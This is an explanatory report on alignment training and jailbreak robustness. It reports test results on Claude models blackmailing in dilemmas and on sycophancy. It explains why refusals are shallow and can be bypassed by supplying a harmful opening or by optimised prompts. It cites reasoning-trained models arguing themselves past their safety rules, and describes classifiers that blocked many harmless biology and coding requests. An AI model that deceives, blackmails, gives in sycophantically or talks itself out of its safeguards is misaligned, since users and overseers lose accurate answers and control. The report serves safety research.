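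Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, shows this risk. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

### Training that carried over further

Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The advice conversations also improved the results of an audit.

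The subject of the conversations accounted for little of the improvement. To produce them, the researchers had Claude write a response and then rewrite it to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. The untrained model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training without the rewriting step, on advice of ordinary quality, lowered the rate only to 19%, while training with it lowered the rate to about 1%.

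Another method trained the model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't mention blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers think the stories changed how the model predicts an AI character will act. They are unsure which features mattered, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

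Behaviour in the dilemmas also improved faster when the researchers varied the reinforcement learning exercises by adding descriptions of unused software tools and a wider range of system prompts, even though the users' requests stayed the same.

These results don't show that the same methods would reduce sycophancy, but they suggest an experiment. Researchers could train a model on conversations that explain why honest disagreement can help a user, leaving out any examples that resemble the tests for deference, capitulation or flattery. They could then measure each behavior separately.

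Successes like these may be unusual. Writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey said that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow effects at first and found the better methods only after trying many versions of the data. Lindsey's team now lists research on generalisation among its priorities.

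*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy. Each agent worked on one failure, read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, and tried to improve the model's scores on several benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

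Fixes can therefore work beyond the tests used to develop them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the agents found such fixes for all ten failures without reducing the models' capabilities. Using several benchmarks may have helped, because a method that teaches only a response to one kind of prompt is less likely to improve results on all of them. But testing a fix on a new benchmark for the same failure is less demanding than testing it on a different form of sycophancy, such as checking for flattery after training against capitulation.

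### Overcorrection

A repair can also go too far and make a model reject valid corrections. Suppose users object to 100 of a model's answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. The table shows how often an invented model gives in before training and after two different repairs:

| | Gives in when its answer was right | Gives in when its answer was wrong | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | 90% |
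| After repair A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| After repair B | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both repairs reduce the model's overall rate of giving in from 90% to 30%. After repair A, the model gives in mostly when it should. After repair B, it gives in less often but is no better at telling a valid objection from a mistaken one. A lower rate is not always an improvement. An ideal model would give in to every valid objection and no others, so its overall rate would be 50%, higher than after either repair.

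Several of the measurements above can give good scores to a model that is merely stubborn or contrary. A model that never changed its mind would keep 100% of its right answers on Chen and colleagues' test of Llama 2. It would also get the best possible score on Yang and colleagues' measure, which counts only how often a model abandons a right answer. On opinion questions, a model that always contradicted the user would score 0% for agreeing with the user, which looks better than a neutral model's 50%.

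Wei and colleagues tested their models only on wrong sums, so a model that disagreed with everything would have got a perfect score. They left out correct sums because the models couldn't recognise them reliably even when no user gave an opinion. Their training examples did include true claims, which makes blanket disagreement less likely, but the test couldn't rule it out.

The averages for Llama 2 13B give a rough estimate of how often it corrected wrong answers after its repair. Once the 64 selected heads were retrained, 47.0% of the model's first answers were right. It kept 86.7% of those, or 40.8% of all questions. Its accuracy after the objection was 47.6%, so the other 6.8% must be wrong answers that it corrected, which is about 13% of its wrong first answers.

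After an objection, the original model was right about 30% of the time. If its first answers were also right 47% of the time, it corrected about 40% of the wrong ones. Training against sycophancy therefore seems to have made the model much better at keeping right answers but worse at correcting wrong ones.

The trade-off was worthwhile in this test, since accuracy after an objection rose from about 30% to 48%. But objections in the test were made to right and wrong answers alike, while real users probably object more often when an answer is wrong. By the same estimates, the original model would be more accurate than the repaired one if fewer than about 28% of the answers users questioned were right.

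## Why safety training leaves models open to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a response that developers have trained a model to refuse. Like training against sycophancy, safety training often works best on prompts similar to its training examples. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But in *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety tests, and their jailbreaks succeeded on all 32.

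Researchers have proposed three main causes: helpfulness conflicts with refusal, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did, and refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a response. The first two come from Wei and colleagues, who had only indirect evidence because they couldn't inspect the training data of the models they studied. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls those two a "prominent hypothesis" and adds a general lack of robustness.

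### Conflict between helpfulness and refusal

Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict, but a jailbreak can be written so that the assistant can't refuse without disobeying an instruction or producing very unlikely text. When Wei and colleagues changed two of their jailbreaks to remove the conflict, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

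They trace the problem to the training objective. The version of RLHF that they take as GPT-4's starting point maximises, roughly:

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

Only the reward term in the training objective can favour refusal. The other two terms favour whatever pretraining made likely, so even a perfect training run sacrifices some safety to satisfy them. If this is the cause, adding more refusal examples under the same objective won't remove the weakness. Wei and colleagues suggest teaching human values from the start of pretraining instead. A developer could also let a separate component, one that isn't rewarded for being helpful, decide whether to refuse.

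In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to a language model's last layer and trained it to judge whether a prompt was harmful, leaving the model itself unchanged. The classifier reliably distinguished openly harmful requests from ordinary tasks. However, it was uncertain about most jailbreaks, and it classified some as harmless when they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. Using a separate classifier avoids the conflict between goals, but the classifier still has to recognise disguised requests.

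### Inputs that safety training didn't cover

Pretraining exposes a model to far more languages, formats and styles than safety training does. The model may therefore understand and answer a harmful request in a form that never appeared among its refusal examples. Adding refusal examples in the missing forms should help close this coverage gap.

The gap between a model's capabilities and its safety training can also grow as models improve. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow instructions in one unusual format, while GPT-4 could but was less likely to refuse harmful instructions written that way. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

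Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this. It compares four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, so it could miss a response that looked harmless without the prompt. The newer systems read the prompt and response together. The newest starts with a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which takes almost no extra compute, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

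The researchers invited outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on most harmful questions in a subject. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
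|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response read separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and response read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell by almost three quarters between the first system and the last, but the drop could be luck. The last system had one in 198,000 attempts, and the first system's rate would have produced only three or four. The three newer systems together give better evidence, with 8 jailbreaks where about 19 would be expected at the first system's rate. This comparison is still rough because the systems protected different models and the researchers changed the payments and test questions partway through.

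In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the last system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on difficult science questions, but two jailbreaks of the kind that defeated the oldest system lowered its score, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that an attacker could find a method that lowers accuracy less.

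### Refusals that are only a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token probabilities of base models and the assistants trained from them at each point in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that.

Those few tokens account for a surprising amount of a model's safety. The Llama 2 7B assistant began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests. Starting the base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%, because a refusal is the most likely continuation of those words.

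A short calculation shows why this protection is fragile:

p(harmful answer) = p(its first token) × p(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose training lowers the probability that a model produces the first token of a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it then completes the answer at 0.9 (these numbers are invented). Harmful answers become 500 times rarer. But if anything causes the model to produce that first token, the chance of a harmful answer is still 90%.

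Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started to comply. People who write example responses don't start answering a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Preference training scores the model's own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the reward has little effect on what the model would write after a different opening.

If this explanation is right, adding the missing examples should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 of them, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They trained the Llama 2 assistant further on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep it useful.

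When a test supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the repair reduced the share of harmful responses from 42–57% to 3–5%, depending on the length of the opening. It worked less well against prompts that a computer had optimised to defeat refusals, reducing the share from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. A coverage gap therefore explains most of the weakness to supplied openings, but possibly less of the weakness to optimised prompts. The repair slightly reduced performance on ordinary requests, with the model's win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

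Fang and colleagues used the same recipe on Llama 3 8B. When the opening of a response was supplied, the rate of harmful responses fell from 69–82% to 0.6%. They then combined the retrained model with their classifier and a rule for uncertain prompts. The rule switches to the retrained model whenever its next-token probabilities differ sharply from the original model's. On Qwen2.5 7B, the combined system lowered the success rates of five published types of jailbreak from 28–85% to 0–9.4%. It scored slightly lower on general conversation but no lower on mathematics. Unlike Anthropic's tests, these didn't include people searching for new weaknesses.

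Other defences use information that the model already has. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the model's activations there. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly those activations distinguished it from a harmless one. This resembles an expression failure, because the model continued the response even though its activations showed that the response was harmful.

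*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request and state a decision before answering. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment, so it doesn't depend on a stock phrase at the start.

### How ordinary training can weaken refusals

Training that has nothing to do with safety can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 assistant to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They repeated the training with a penalty that kept the first five tokens of each response close to the original model's predictions. This time the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

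Training a model in mathematical or coding reasoning can make it much more likely to answer harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before this training and to 60–95% afterwards. In 20–60% of the harmful cases, the model's written reasoning included an argument for setting its safety rules aside.

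The models could still recognize harmful requests, labelling 95–99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers found that reasoning training had strengthened activity along a direction associated with compliance.

Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data brought the refusal rate back above 95% without harming the model's reasoning. This suggests a coverage gap, since the original data taught the model to reason about problems but not about whether to help. However, 50 examples are too few to teach a model about every type of harm in the test. They probably worked because the model could already recognise harmful requests and mainly needed to learn to refuse them, so the failure was partly one of expression.

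### What adversarial images show about data and bias

These repairs used a few hundred training examples or fewer, but each addressed a specific weakness. Nobody has calculated how many would protect a language model against every possible prompt. Researchers have proved results about the amount of training data needed for a simpler problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice.

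Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two artificial problems. In both, an example x is a list of d numbers with a label y, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the first problem, called the Gaussian model, each example is:

x = y·θ + noise

Here θ is a fixed list that the learner doesn't know, with entries of typical size 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

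Schmidt and colleagues prove that one training example is enough to keep ordinary error at or below 1% with high probability. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get weights w = y·x, then labels each new example by the sign of w·x. Any single entry may be mostly noise, but the signal adds up to about d over all d entries. The noise partly cancels and adds up to only about σ²·√d, a small fraction of d.

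Now suppose an attacker can change every entry by up to ε. The most damaging attack moves each entry against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by:

shift = ε × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

With one training example and a large d, the weights are mostly noise, so this shift is about ε·σ·d. At the largest σ allowed, it grows as d^(5/4) and eventually exceeds the signal, which grows only as d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the attack becomes harmless when n is at least about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²·√d at the largest σ.

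For a fixed ε of up to 1/4, the proofs place the number of examples needed between these limits, where A and B are constants:

A·ε²·√d / log d ≤ n ≤ B·ε²·√d

With fewer examples than the lower limit, the expected error under attack is close to 50%, no better than guessing. Increasing d from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the upper limit by ten, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The lower limit applies to every possible learner, so changing the architecture or objective cannot make up for too little data.

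In the second problem, the Bernoulli model, every entry is +1 or −1. Each entry of x matches the corresponding entry of y·θ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ can be as small as a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the entries, needs on the order of √d / log d examples to resist attacks about as large as τ.

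A nonlinear step removes this extra requirement. Before classifying, the learner replaces every positive entry with +1 and every negative entry with −1. An attack that changes each entry by less than 1 can't turn a +1 negative or a −1 positive, so this step undoes it. One example is then enough for an error of at most 1%, even under attack. Since a different learner succeeds with the same data, the linear classifier's difficulty came from its inductive bias.

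Tests on real pictures gave similar results. Adding a step of this kind greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on small colour photographs. On the photographs, a network trained against attacks learned its training set perfectly but got only 47% of new pictures right under attack. A gap that wide suggests more data would help.

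The theorems don't apply directly to jailbreaks, because they assume a limit on how much an attacker can change each number in the input, whereas a user can rewrite a whole prompt. They do show that the symptom isn't enough to identify the cause. Both problems produce a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs and fails under attack, but only the Gaussian problem requires more data.

### Classifiers and routing around Claude Fable 5

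Developers now put extra safeguards around their most capable models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Outside testers in a paid programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

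Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, and a new classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

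Some of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in August. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

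The classifiers interrupted professional users and testers more often than the average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of tasks in one set of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Another tester found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says in the system card for the later Fable 5.1 that the new model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

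The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured is far lower because their classifiers covered only a narrow set of weapons topics. Even at that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500, most of them probably harmless.

### Whether full robustness is possible

Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This is unproven, but tests by official evaluators support it. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI says it fixed the specific jailbreaks AISI reported.

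There is also good evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find for some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. They did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold.

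The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks, and finding no jailbreaks with one set of methods doesn't rule out an easier method that works. New methods can also undo earlier progress. In February 2026, the month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI developed a more powerful automated method for testing closed models, according to a review by the US think tank CNAS (2026).

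Safeguards against jailbreaks have improved where companies direct their effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that every safeguard remained vulnerable, and he credited the improvements to investment rather than to more capable models. Finding a jailbreak for one model took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

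A developer can therefore make jailbreaks much harder in a chosen area but cannot eliminate them. Anthropic aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the surrounding classifiers, leaving only the refusals it learned in training.
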